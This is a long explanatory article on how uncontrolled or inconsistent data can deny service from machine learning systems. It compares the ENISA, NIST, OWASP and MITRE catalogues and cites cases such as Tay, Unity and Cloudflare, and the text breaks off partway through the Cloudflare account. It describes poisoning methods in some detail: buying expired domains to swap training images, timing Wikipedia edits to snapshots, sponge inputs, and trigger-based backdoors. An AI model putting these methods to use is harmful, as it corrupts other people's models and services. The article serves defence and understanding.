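# Controlling training and inference data to prevent denial of service in machine learning systems

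## What the threat is and what the control asks for

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to detect stolen cards, email providers use it to filter spam, and chatbots run on very large models of the same general kind. Developers build a model from past examples, and the finished model then takes in new data with every request. Bad data at either stage can crash the service, make it extremely slow or make its output useless. Security engineers call this a denial of service, and here the term covers accidents as well as attacks.

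In December 2021 the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), which advises EU governments and companies on computer security, published *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a catalogue of threats to machine learning and of protective measures, called controls. One of the threats is "denial of service due to inconsistent data or a sponge example". A sponge example is an input built to make a model use as much computing time or energy as possible. The matching control is "Control all data used by the ML model". Both entries are only a few lines long. The control covers much more than this threat, and some failures that look identical to a user are not part of the threat.

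### How a model uses data

A bank that wants to stop payments made with stolen cards can train a model on its records of past purchases. For most of these, it knows whether the cardholder disputed the charge, so it can label them "fraud" or "legitimate". A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's output matches the labels as closely as possible. The bank then uses the finished model to score new, unlabeled purchases, which is called inference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the life of such a model into a training stage and a deployment stage.

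The model receives each purchase as a fixed list of values called features, which give the amount, hour, country and type of shop. A chain of software called the data pipeline produces this list. A card terminal sends a message, one program extracts the fields, another handles missing or duplicate entries, and a third calculates derived values such as the number of purchases in the last hour. A bank may well have two pipelines run by different teams, one that assembles old records in bulk for training and one that processes live purchases in milliseconds. Nothing in the model's arithmetic guarantees that "amount" means the same thing in both pipelines.

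### Availability, and three ways to lose it

Computer security traditionally classifies harm by which of three properties it breaks. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information, and a thief who extracts customers' purchase histories from the fraud model breaks it. Integrity means that nobody has changed the information without authority, and a thief who manipulates the model into approving a particular stolen card breaks it. Availability means that legitimate users can reach the system in time for it to be useful, and an attacker who takes the scoring service down on the last Saturday before Christmas breaks it. Vassilev and colleagues use the same three properties, though they call confidentiality "privacy", and they define an availability attack as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services.

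A crash is the most obvious loss of availability. The program receives data it cannot handle and stops, as happened at Cloudflare in November 2025, when a data file for a bot-detection model exceeded a fixed limit. A slowdown leaves the program running, but its answers come too late. For example, a fraud model that checks card payments may fail if it takes more than a second or two to respond.

In the remaining form, the service answers promptly and reports no errors, but its output is too poor to use. This borders on a loss of integrity, because integrity attacks also produce wrong answers. The difference is how much of the service remains usable. If the fraud model wrongly approves one criminal's card, every other customer can still pay, but if it declines nearly everyone, it is no more useful than if the bank had switched it off. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction for poisoning,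 the deliberate alteration of training data. In their account, poisoning aimed at availability typically degrades a model on all inputs, while poisoning aimed at integrity changes its output on a small chosen set.

### Four failures of one fraud model

A toy version of the bank's model makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that it uses a single feature, the amount *a* in euros, and computes the probability of fraud as

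*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.01*a*)).

The weights are invented. The bank declines a purchase when *p* exceeds 0.5, which happens when *a* exceeds 400. A €35 grocery bill scores about 0.025 and goes through.

Now the company that supplies the payment messages updates its software and starts sending amounts in cents. The grocery bill arrives as 3,500, the exponent becomes −31, and *p* is 1 to a dozen decimal places. The bank now declines every purchase above four euros. No program raises an error, because the value is still a positive number in the right field. This is inconsistent data, meaning data that do not match the format, type, size, units, timing or meaning that the model or the software around it requires. It is also training-serving skew, because the pipeline that produced the training data used euros and the one that produces the live data uses cents. If the supplier had sent the text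 "35,00 EUR" instead, the program that turns text into numbers would probably have crashed, which would have been easier to notice.

In the second case, the amounts are correct but the labels are false. Suppose the model also uses the merchant as a feature, and the training records include 1,000 purchases at a chain of petrol stations, 2 of them fraudulent. Attackers make another 1,000 genuine purchases there and dispute every one, so the bank records them as fraud. The share of the chain's purchases labelled as fraud rises from 0.2 per cent to just over 50 per cent (1,002 out of 2,000), and after its next training the model will score an ordinary fill-up at around 0.5, which is the bank's cut-off. This is a poisoning attack, and making the whole model useless this way would require repeating it across much of the bank's business. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an availability attack using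 only false labels may need a large percentage of poisoned samples. An attacker who wanted stolen cards approved would instead get a handful of frauds labelled "legitimate", which would be an attack on integrity.

An attacker can't make a sponge example using the amount field alone, because the formula takes the same few operations for €5 as for €5,000. But suppose the bank adds a language model that reads the shop's free-text description. In many such models, one central step compares every piece of the text with every other, so the work in that step grows with the square of the length. A description 100 times longer than usual needs 10,000 times as many comparisons. Someone who can register as a merchant could attach such a description to each purchase, with an ordinary amount, and everybody else's payments would wait in the queue behind it.

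The last case is drift, a change in the world that makes a model fit less well than it did. It involves no attacker and no mistake. Over two years, the bank's customers start buying furniture and flights by card, and purchases above €400, once rare and often fraudulent, become routine. The amounts are accurate, in euros and from known terminals, but the formula still declines the purchases.

The change to cents, the false labels and the drift all leave a customer at the till with a card that does not work. The bank has good reason to tell them apart, because the remedies conflict. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent records. If the cause is instead the attackers' disputed purchases, retraining feeds the model more of them, and if it is the change to cents, the new training set will mix two units under one name.

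### ENISA's entry

ENISA reviewed more than 200 documents, consulted a working group of experts and identified six broad threats, seven sub-threats and 37 controls. It lists denial of service as a sub-threat of "failure or malfunction of ML application", alongside human error and security incidents that staff fail to report. ENISA's definition covers two causes. Algorithms usually take input in a defined format, so input in an inappropriate format could cause a denial of service even without an attacker. A malicious user may also construct a sponge example, an input designed to lengthen the model's computation, which could have the same result.

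A strict reading of "format" would cover the text "35,00 EUR" but not the cents. The wider reading seems better, since ENISA uses "inconsistent data" in the name of the sub-threat and asks in the matching control for checks on consistency as well as format. Drift seems to fall outside the threat, because ENISA excludes from the parent threat cases where an algorithm is "not accurate enough to handle all real-life situations" that it meets, which describes the furniture and the flights fairly well. ENISA addresses that problem in a separate control, where it asks for training data that represent the real conditions in which the model will work.

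For each threat, the catalogue lists the vulnerabilities that expose a system to it. Denial of service due to inconsistent data or a sponge example has one, "use of uncontrolled data", which is also among the eleven listed for poisoning. ENISA does not define the phrase, but the checks in the control suggest that it means data whose source, integrity, format or content nobody has checked before the model uses them.

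This diagnosis explains the cents and the false labels well, but the sponge example less well. The long shop description may come from a registered merchant, arrive unaltered and meet every format rule, and it will still hold up the queue unless someone has limited length or computing time. Only the length limit is a check on data. A limit on computing time is part of the service, and readers would not infer the need for one from the phrase "uncontrolled data".

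### The five parts of the control

ENISA gives the control two purposes, to make sure that data suit the model and to limit the intake of malicious data, and then lists five requirements:

1. Evaluate how far each source deserves trust, given what the application is for. The bank's own terminal records and a fraud data set bought from a broker call for different answers.
2. Protect the integrity of the data along the whole supply chain, from the first recording to the model. Digital signatures and hashes, which reveal later changes, are the usual tools.
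3. Verify format and consistency. For the bank this means that the amount is present, is a number, and is in euros.
4. Check the content for anomalies, either automatically or by having people inspect a selection.
5. Where the data carry labels, make sure that whoever issued the labels is trustworthy.

Meeting one requirement does not remove the need for the others. Perfect integrity protection would still have let the supplier's amounts in cents reach the model, because the supplier sent them that way. A rule that amounts must be positive numbers would also have let them through. A comparison with the previous day's typical amount would have caught them within minutes, as would a field stating the currency unit. The disputed petrol purchases fully meet the second and third requirements, since they are genuine transactions in the right format. Only questioning the people who issued the labels,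 or the sudden run of disputes at one chain, would expose them.

ENISA attaches two narrower controls to this one: using reliable sources and removing suspicious samples from the training set. For the first, it gives the example of a project that takes labelled images from a public library, and asks whether the contributors can be trusted enough to rely on their images and labels. ENISA classes the whole group as "technical" controls, its category for classic security measures, and has a separate category for measures specific to machine learning. That seems right for checking sources and formats, which any payment system also has to do. It is more doubtful for finding poisoned samples, because the damage they do depends on how the training algorithm uses the data.

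ENISA divides a model's lifecycle into ten stages: data collection, cleaning, preprocessing, design, training, testing, optimisation, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. It marks the denial-of-service sub-threat only at the last stage, which stands for the model in operation, but marks the control at all ten. Part of the reason for this apparent mismatch is that the control also addresses poisoning, which ENISA marks at eight stages, including data collection and training. The fraud model illustrates another part. The failure with the cents appeared in operation, but the bank fixed the meaning of "amount" when it trained the model, and a check on live data can only compare the data with what somebody wrote down at that time.

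ENISA gives the same ten marks to most of its organisational and technical controls, so they do little to help a bank with limited staff decide where to begin. ENISA also concedes that nobody has validated the controls in depth for machine learning or standardised how to carry them out, and that some of them reduce performance.

### How NIST, OWASP and MITRE draw the lines

Three other widely used catalogues cover the same ground but divide it differently. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues list three kinds of attack under availability: data poisoning, where the attacker controls a fraction of the training set; model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters; and energy-latency attacks, their name for what sponge examples do, where the attacker only needs to be able to send queries. NIST therefore puts the false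 labels and the long shop description in the same category, while ENISA puts them under separate threats. Vassilev and colleagues add that an attack on availability can begin in training even though its effects typically appear in deployment. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they also list prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads.

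This scheme covers only deliberate attacks. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so the cents and drift examples fall outside it. They also treat backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger, as violations of integrity. They say the same of targeted poisoning, which includes poisoning a language model to give degenerate output whenever a query contains a certain word or phrase. But if the phrase is the name of a large customer, that customer has lost the service. It makes more sense to count poisoning as availability poisoning whenever it is meant to make the model unusable, whether always or only when the trigger appears.

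OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on large language models. The entry closest to denial of service, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers applications that let users conduct "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". It groups loss of service with runaway bills and the theft of a model by repeated querying. Its remedies include limits on input size, quotas for each user and timeouts. OWASP blames uncontrolled use, which explains the sponge example better than the uncontrolled data that ENISA blames.

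OWASP (2026) replaced that edition in August 2026. The security company Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the entry has climbed from tenth place to sixth, and that its emphasis has moved from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends next to nothing to trigger computation that is expensive for the victim. On this view, counting requests is no longer enough, because one request to a model that reasons at length can cost as much as many simple ones. Data and model poisoning is a separate entry, in fifth place. The ranks are mostly opinion, since a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the weight and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents for the rest.

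MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit still updates, groups techniques by their purpose at each step of an attack. One purpose, "Impact", covers both disrupted availability and compromised integrity in version 2026.07. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* covers floods of requests and inputs crafted to demand heavy, useless computation. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* describes a separate technique, which covers attempts to run up the victim's bill through many simple queries, a few expensive ones, or prompts that make AI agents consume resources. The distinction between the two techniques is thin, since MITRE lists delays and unavailability among the results of cost harvesting.

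Other parts of ATLAS list poisoning both as preparation for a later attack and as a way for an intruder to keep a foothold. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) reports that researchers added a technique for corrupted data under Impact in 2024, but its name, "Erode Database Integrity", presents the harm as a loss of integrity. The supplier's switch to cents would not fall under any of MITRE's headings, because each covers only an adversary's actions. Of the four catalogues, only ENISA's treats an unintended mismatch as a denial of service.

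## How uncontrolled data sources let bad data in

To judge how well it controls a source of data, an organisation can ask three questions:

1. Who can write to it?
2. Can they still write to it after somebody has reviewed it?
3. Is what the model reads the same as what the reviewer saw?

The last two questions sound alike but can have different answers. The owner of a web page can rewrite it at any time, but this does no harm to a company that trains on a copy it saved when it reviewed the page. Conversely, a company may keep outsiders from changing its data, but one of its own programs may still alter the data on the way to the model, for example by cutting off long text. The most exposed source is one that strangers can change at any moment and that nobody checks before the model uses the data.

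Five common kinds of source compare roughly as follows. The answers describe typical arrangements, and a careful organisation can improve on most of them.

| Source | Who can write to it? | After the review? | Does the model read what the reviewer saw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Anyone who owns, buys or can post on a website | Yes | Only if the developer kept a copy |
| User feedback | Any user, or one person with many accounts | Yes, all the time | Often there is no reviewer |
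| Business partner | The partner's staff and software | Yes, with each delivery | The reviewer may have seen only an early sample |
| Hired labellers | The labellers | Rarely, once they have delivered | Yes, but the reviewer saw only a selection |
| The organisation's own records | Its staff and software, and indirectly its customers | Yes, with each software change | Not if the pipeline has changed since |

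### Web pages that change after the review

Large image models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many publishers of such collections distribute only an index of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants to train on the collection downloads the pictures themselves, perhaps years after the index was published. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies how an attacker could use that delay.

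The first attack, split-view poisoning, relies on domain registrations expiring. When the holder stops paying the renewal fee, anyone can buy the name and serve any picture at the old addresses. The buyer cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the index, so the new pictures are paired with the old captions.

In the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues examined, between 0.29 and 6.48 per cent of the images were hosted on expired domains, with the highest share in the oldest collection. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 to 0.61 per cent of the images, depending on the collection, according to the paper's table, though its text gives 0.02 to 0.79 per cent. For $60, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. New collections are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out in August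 2022, an attacker could already have taken control of 0.1 per cent of its images for under $1,000, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection process.

This matters because people still download the collections. To measure how often, the researchers bought six expired domains for each collection, returned only error messages, and logged the requests. They counted a download when a single internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the listed images on those domains and little else. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

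They also tested whether pictures alone are enough to influence a model. On their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection, and trained a model on the result. The attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time at making the model misclassify a chosen picture, and more than 90 per cent of the time at making a safety filter label a chosen picture unsafe. The filter attack comes close to a denial of service for one person, because the service would refuse their harmless picture, but neither attack makes a model unusable in general.

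Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that an attacker had already taken over a domain and replaced its images, and found none. In one collection of 3.3 million images, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements. But even without attackers, the images people download are often not the ones the publisher indexed. Of those 3.3 million images, first downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million were identical to the originals, though resizing an image or saving it in another format is enough to change the file.

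Six of the collections now publish hashes of their images, so a downloader can discard changed files. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, but the check protects only people who turn it on. Three collections released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes when the researchers updated it.

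### Edits timed to a snapshot

Vandalism on Wikipedia can end up in training data even though volunteers usually undo it within minutes, because developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia rather than the live version. Wikipedia produces snapshots of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. A false sentence that is present when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call exploiting this "frontrunning".

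The attacker has to know when the program will reach a given article. A full snapshot takes nearly a day, but several copies of the program work through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia publishes the start time. The estimate is therefore simple:

*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*′ − *t*₀′),

where *t*₀ is the start of the current snapshot, *t*₀′ is the start of the previous one, and *t*′ is the time at which the program reached the article on that occasion. If it took seven hours last time, the attacker should expect about seven hours this time. Wikipedia doesn't publish *t*′, but the researchers could infer it from which edits had made it into the previous snapshot. Most of their predictions were within about 30 minutes.

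An edit fails if it is made after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer undoes it first. About 32 per cent of the reversals that the researchers studied took more than an hour, which can leave false text in place long enough to be copied. They estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles. Estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

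These figures come from edit histories because the researchers thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia. They concede that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5 per cent. But they also assumed only one attempt per article, and an attacker who cared about a particular article could keep trying.

Wikipedia also makes up a smaller share of training data than it once did. It supplied over three quarters of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives its share of the documents in a modern training collection as only 0.067 per cent. Poisoning 6.5 per cent of those Wikipedia documents would affect about 4 in every 100,000 documents in the collection, but that is still some 44,000 in a collection of a billion. In *A small amount of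 bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, Nolan (2025) reports research in which a few hundred were enough to poison a model.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors make in that time. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the vandalism. General web crawls have no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors and no trusted original to check a page against.

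### Users as a source

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young adults, on Twitter. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes its website as saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist messages and Microsoft had deactivated it, according to the BBC's *Tay*. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* says that Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by then, but The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) gives that as the number of tweets Microsoft deleted. One of the two is probably wrong about what the figure counts.

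The evidence that users poisoned Tay is weaker than many accounts suggest. In Microsoft's apology, Peter Lee, then its head of research, admitted a critical oversight and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but PCWorld notes that he did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it had both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. The Hacker News reports that users dictated some of the offensive tweets, but that Tay generated others itself.

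The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If Tay only repeated what people typed, its training data were not the problem, and Microsoft needed to restrict that one function. If Tay did learn the phrases, its answers to the three questions were close to the worst possible, because anybody on Twitter could write to it at any time and what it learned took effect before a reviewer could see it. In either case, Tay did not crash, and it kept answering promptly until Microsoft judged its output bad enough to take it offline.

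A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is a milder version of the same source. It gives users less freedom than a text box, but one person with a thousand accounts can still vote a thousand times. A developer can collect the votes, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and only then train on a fixed batch. This changes the answers to two of the three questions, but the model learns more slowly.

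### A business partner's bad data

Unity, which makes software for building video games, also places advertisements in them. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to choose which players see which advertisement. In May 2022, chief executive John Riccitiello told investors in Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022) that two problems had hurt its advertising business. A fault in Unity's platform had made Pinpointer less accurate, and the company had lost the value of part of its training data, "due in part to us ingesting bad data from a large customer".

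Unity estimated the damage at about $110 million in 2022, with roughly 60 per cent of it in the second quarter, 30 per cent in the third and 10 per cent in the fourth. That sum includes the effects of the platform fault and of the features Unity postponed while its engineers worked on repairs, though people often attribute all of it to bad data. Unity has not said how much of the damage the customer's data alone caused. It lowered its revenue forecast for the year to between $1,350 million and $1,425 million, or growth of 22 to 28 per cent, after earlier hoping for up to 36 per cent.

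Riccitiello said Unity would first rebuild the data, then retrain and improve the models, and only then win back revenue as customers increased their spending. The advertising service kept running throughout, but the company expected to feel the effects for three more quarters, far longer than the hour or less it can take to restore a crashed server.

Riccitiello did not describe what was wrong with the data, and nothing in his remarks suggests malice. He called the problem "self-inflicted". Asking who could write to the source would not have helped much, because it was a known customer with every reason to want the advertising to work. A customer that a company vetted when signing the contract can still send quite different data two years later, much as the payment supplier in the fraud example switched to cents. Unity's remedies fit this reading, since the monitoring, alerting and recovery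 systems it announced deal with the data that arrives and what to do when that data is bad.

### Labellers and the organisation's own records

Hired labellers usually can't change the data, but they decide what the model will take the data to mean. A common safeguard is to give each item to three people and accept the majority's answer. If each of them is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases:

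3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

In practice, the labellers' mistakes are probably not independent. Three people who follow the same ambiguous instruction will tend to make the same mistake, and so will three people who secretly paste the item into the same chatbot. If they share every mistake, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as each person alone, and the unanimous votes look like proof of quality. A bank can catch shared mistakes by mixing in purchases whose true labels it already knows and checking the labellers' answers against them.

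Outsiders can add data to an organisation's own records even without a password. The criminals at the petrol stations never accessed the bank's database directly, but every dispute they filed became a label in it. Internal software also writes to these records, and people tend to check its output less because they trust it. Cloudflare itself produced the oversized file that brought it down in November 2025.

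A model can also contaminate its own future training data. Cardholders dispute only purchases that went through, so the bank never learns whether a declined purchase was fraudulent. If it fills the gap by recording every declined purchase as "fraud", a single day of the cents fault would add a huge number of grocery bills labeled "fraud", and the next model would learn to decline grocery bills even after the supplier had gone back to euros. The bank should keep declined purchases out of the training set, or label them only after an investigation.

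### Campaigns to feed crawlers bad text

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that anyone can publish text online that may end up in a model's training data. In 2026 some people are doing so to damage the models. Futurism reported in January on Poison Fountain, a project that gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links receive code with deliberate logic errors. The project states on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and promises a practically endless supply of this code. According to an anonymous source quoted by The Register, its members work for major American AI companies, but nobody outside the project seems to have confirmed this.

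Other people poison data for narrower reasons. Some artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures slightly before posting them, so that models trained on them learn the wrong thing. An essay in Stuff (2026) presents data poisoning as civil disobedience and compares it to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute.

Crawler traps, or "tarpits", such as Nepenthes and Iocaine generate pages that waste a crawler's time and bandwidth. Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* describes a similar commercial tool from Cloudflare, which leads unauthorised crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages because simply blocking a crawler can alert its operator. Such traps are closer to denial of service against the crawler than to poisoning, though the crawler may add the useless text to the data it collects.

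The claims made for these methods go well beyond the evidence. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online opposition to AI, counted 151 data-poisoning actions and 64 tarpit actions. People discussing these methods disagreed about whether the output would get past the filters developers apply to training data. In 11 threads, people asserted that it would, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. To test this, the study collected or reproduced the output of Poison Fountain, Iocaine and Nepenthes. According to the study, nobody had measured the output of such text and code tools before. To succeed, text that passes a filter would also have to change how a model behaves.

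*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes the best-known success of 2026, in which members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted the invented news that Donald Trump had died of rabies. For a time, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it as fact. Search summaries generally draw on pages retrieved when a user asks a question, so the attack probably worked without altering any model, and nobody has shown that it involved training. The summary was soon correct again. Gray quotes Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, who considers such attacks "pretty effective" but gives no figures. A Reddit spokesperson told Gray that improved detection had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, by the company's own count.

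Governments may be trying something similar. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes thousands of fake websites and imitations of Wikipedia, which it attributes to an agency linked to the Kremlin. This OECD summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details. A propagandist wants the chatbot to keep working and keep its audience, so this is an attack on integrity.

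TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large developers are hard targets because they filter and review their data, and that hospitals, banks and government agencies may be easier ones because they often use narrower data sets with fewer checks. This seems right on proportions alone, since a thousand bad documents are a tenth of a collection of 10,000 and a millionth of a collection of a billion, but the share is not the only thing that matters. The campaigns could therefore do the most harm to organisations their supporters never had in mind. It is still unclear how much of the planted text reaches training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces a method for finding out, which follows text planted on web pages through crawling, extraction and filtering.

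### Machine-written text of unknown origin

Most machine-written text on the web comes from people who don't intend to harm a model. They publish product descriptions, articles and answers written by a chatbot, usually without labeling them, and crawlers collect these along with everything else. A reviewer may find nothing wrong with such a page, but a large collection of them may do harm because of what it lacks.

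Suppose a fact appears in 1 of every 1,000 documents. A model learns this frequency perfectly and then writes 1,000 documents, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the second model cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained in the same way. Common facts survive this process for much longer than rare ones.

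*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", in which models trained on earlier models' output first lose the rare cases and later produce output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data. The researchers trained each generation of a small language model (125 million parameters) on text from the one before, and after several rounds the output had deteriorated badly. The deterioration was minor when they kept a tenth of the original human text in every round.

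Critics seized on that condition. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that real developers don't throw away their old data each time they add new text. They analysed a simple statistical model, linear regression, in which the first generation makes an error of size *c*. If each generation trains only on the output of the last, the error after *n* generations is *nc*. If the synthetic data are added to everything that came before, it is

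*c*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds about 1.64*c*. After ten generations, that is 10*c* against 1.55*c*. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

A bounded error can still be a problem. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also studied regression and found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can eventually stop larger training sets from improving the model. This is compatible with the bounded-error result, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming forecasts rest on assumptions that do not match how developers work.

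A milder form of the worry persists in 2026. Fordyce told Gray that AI companies are running out of natural text and will use more synthetic text, so they value human writing such as Reddit's highly, even if some of it is poisoned. He forecasts that models will produce more low-quality text as a result. Large developers can limit the risk by keeping the collections they made before chatbots became common, since these contain very little machine-written text. A small company that retrains its support chatbot every month on the chatbot's own conversations, and deletes the older ones to save space, is working under conditions much closer to those of the experiment in which the models collapsed.

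## How inconsistent data stop a model or its service

The damage from bad data depends mostly on the first program that handles them. That program may stop with an error, replace the bad value with a default such as zero, or pass the value on unchanged. Of the three, a crash does the most damage in the first minute, but staff notice it at once. If the program instead substitutes a default or passes the bad value on, a bank could run its fraud model on wrong values for weeks before anyone connected customers' complaints with the data.

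The program's behaviour depends partly on how the data fail to match. The last column of this table describes common behaviour, which a careful programmer can change.

| What does not match | Example from the fraud model | What software usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A message lacks the country field, or has its fields in a new order | Crashes if it finds fields by name; passes on wrong values if it counts positions |
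| Type | "35,00 EUR" arrives where a number belongs | Crashes, or substitutes a default if somebody planned for the case |
| Range or unit | The amount arrives in cents instead of euros | Passes on the wrong value |
| Size | A shop description is 100 times its usual length | Crashes at a fixed limit, or cuts off the excess |
| Timing | The count of purchases in the last hour is two hours old | Passes on the old value, or substitutes a default once the value expires |
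| Meaning | "Country" now refers to the cardholder instead of the shop | Passes on the wrong value |

Software tends to catch mismatches of structure and type because it has to locate a value and handle it as text or a number in order to process it. But most programs do not record whether a number is in euros or cents, or whose country a country code refers to, so someone has to write checks for these.

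A simple range check can miss even a structural mismatch. If a program identifies fields by position and the supplier swaps the amount and the hour, a €35 purchase at 14:00 becomes a €14 purchase at hour 35, which the check would reject. But a €20 purchase at 9:00 becomes a €9 purchase at 20:00, which looks normal.

The same mismatches occur in a model's output. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a study of a public-sector machine learning project, describes a product that needed three categories with their scores but received one category with three scores. Both versions contain three scores, so a program that checked only the number of scores would have accepted either.

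Replacing unreadable data with a default value can do more harm than a crash, because the model processes the default as a real value. If the bank replaced every unreadable amount with zero, the toy formula would give a fraud probability of about 0.018, and all of those purchases would go through.

A single byte can cause a similar problem in a language model. A program called a tokenizer splits text into pieces, or tokens, and gives the model a number for each. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, had no token for one of the bytes that text can contain. It substituted the end-of-text marker, so the model could receive that marker in the middle of a document. Ordinary text rarely contains the byte, which is probably why nobody had noticed.

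### When training data and live data differ

Training-serving skew can arise even when the training and serving pipelines each work as their own teams intended. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes two sources. The training data may include information that was not yet available at prediction time, or the two pipelines may calculate the same feature with different code.

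Late data can easily let future information into training. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card at 14:50, 14:52 and 14:55 and tries again at 15:00. The shops used at 14:52 and 14:55 have slow terminals, so their reports reach the bank only at 15:03. At 15:00 the live pipeline therefore counts one earlier purchase in the last hour, while the training pipeline, which runs at night on complete records, counts three. The model learns to associate three purchases in an hour with fraud, but in use it seldom receives all three in time. The bank's tests will not reveal this problem if they use the same nightly records.

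ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, frequently finds that a new recommendation model does significantly better on stored data but worse on live users, according to *USDB* (2026). The measure on stored data is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as a video that the user watched, above a randomly chosen negative one. *USDB* names differences between the stored and live records of each user's behaviour as a primary cause. For example, signals about long videos can arrive minutes or hours late.

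The bank needs to know when each record arrived as well as its time stamp, because discarding everything stamped after 15:00 would not remove the late reports, which are stamped 14:52 and 14:55. The conventional solution is to save a complete copy of the model's input for every request. ByteDance saves only the latest actions and the relevant time stamps, rebuilds the rest from its archive, and uses version information to leave out records that the live model did not have.

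Both pipelines can call the same program to prevent differences in code. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) does this for a language model that ranks job candidates, where one versioned configuration determines how records become text in both training and use. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) claims that shared code guarantees identical transformations and so removes this silent failure by design.

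Shared code does not correct a change of units. It would treat the payment supplier's 3,500 cents exactly as it treated 3,500 euros in training, and the bank would still decline the grocery payment. Shared code also does not make live values fresher, and *Feature Freshness Budgets* points out that neither shared code nor correct time matching reveals how stale a live value is.

Skew usually makes a service worse without making it unusable, and somewhat poorer video recommendations are not a denial of service.

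### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine learning model to score every request for signs that a program sent it rather than a person, and customers can write rules that block requests with certain scores. The model depends on a file that lists its features. A program regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so Cloudflare can react quickly to new bots.

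Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account on the day of the outage, with all times in UTC. The failure developed in six steps:

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on a database cluster. Until then, a query about a table's columns had returned only those in a database called "default". Now it could also return the columns of the underlying tables, which are in a database called "r0".
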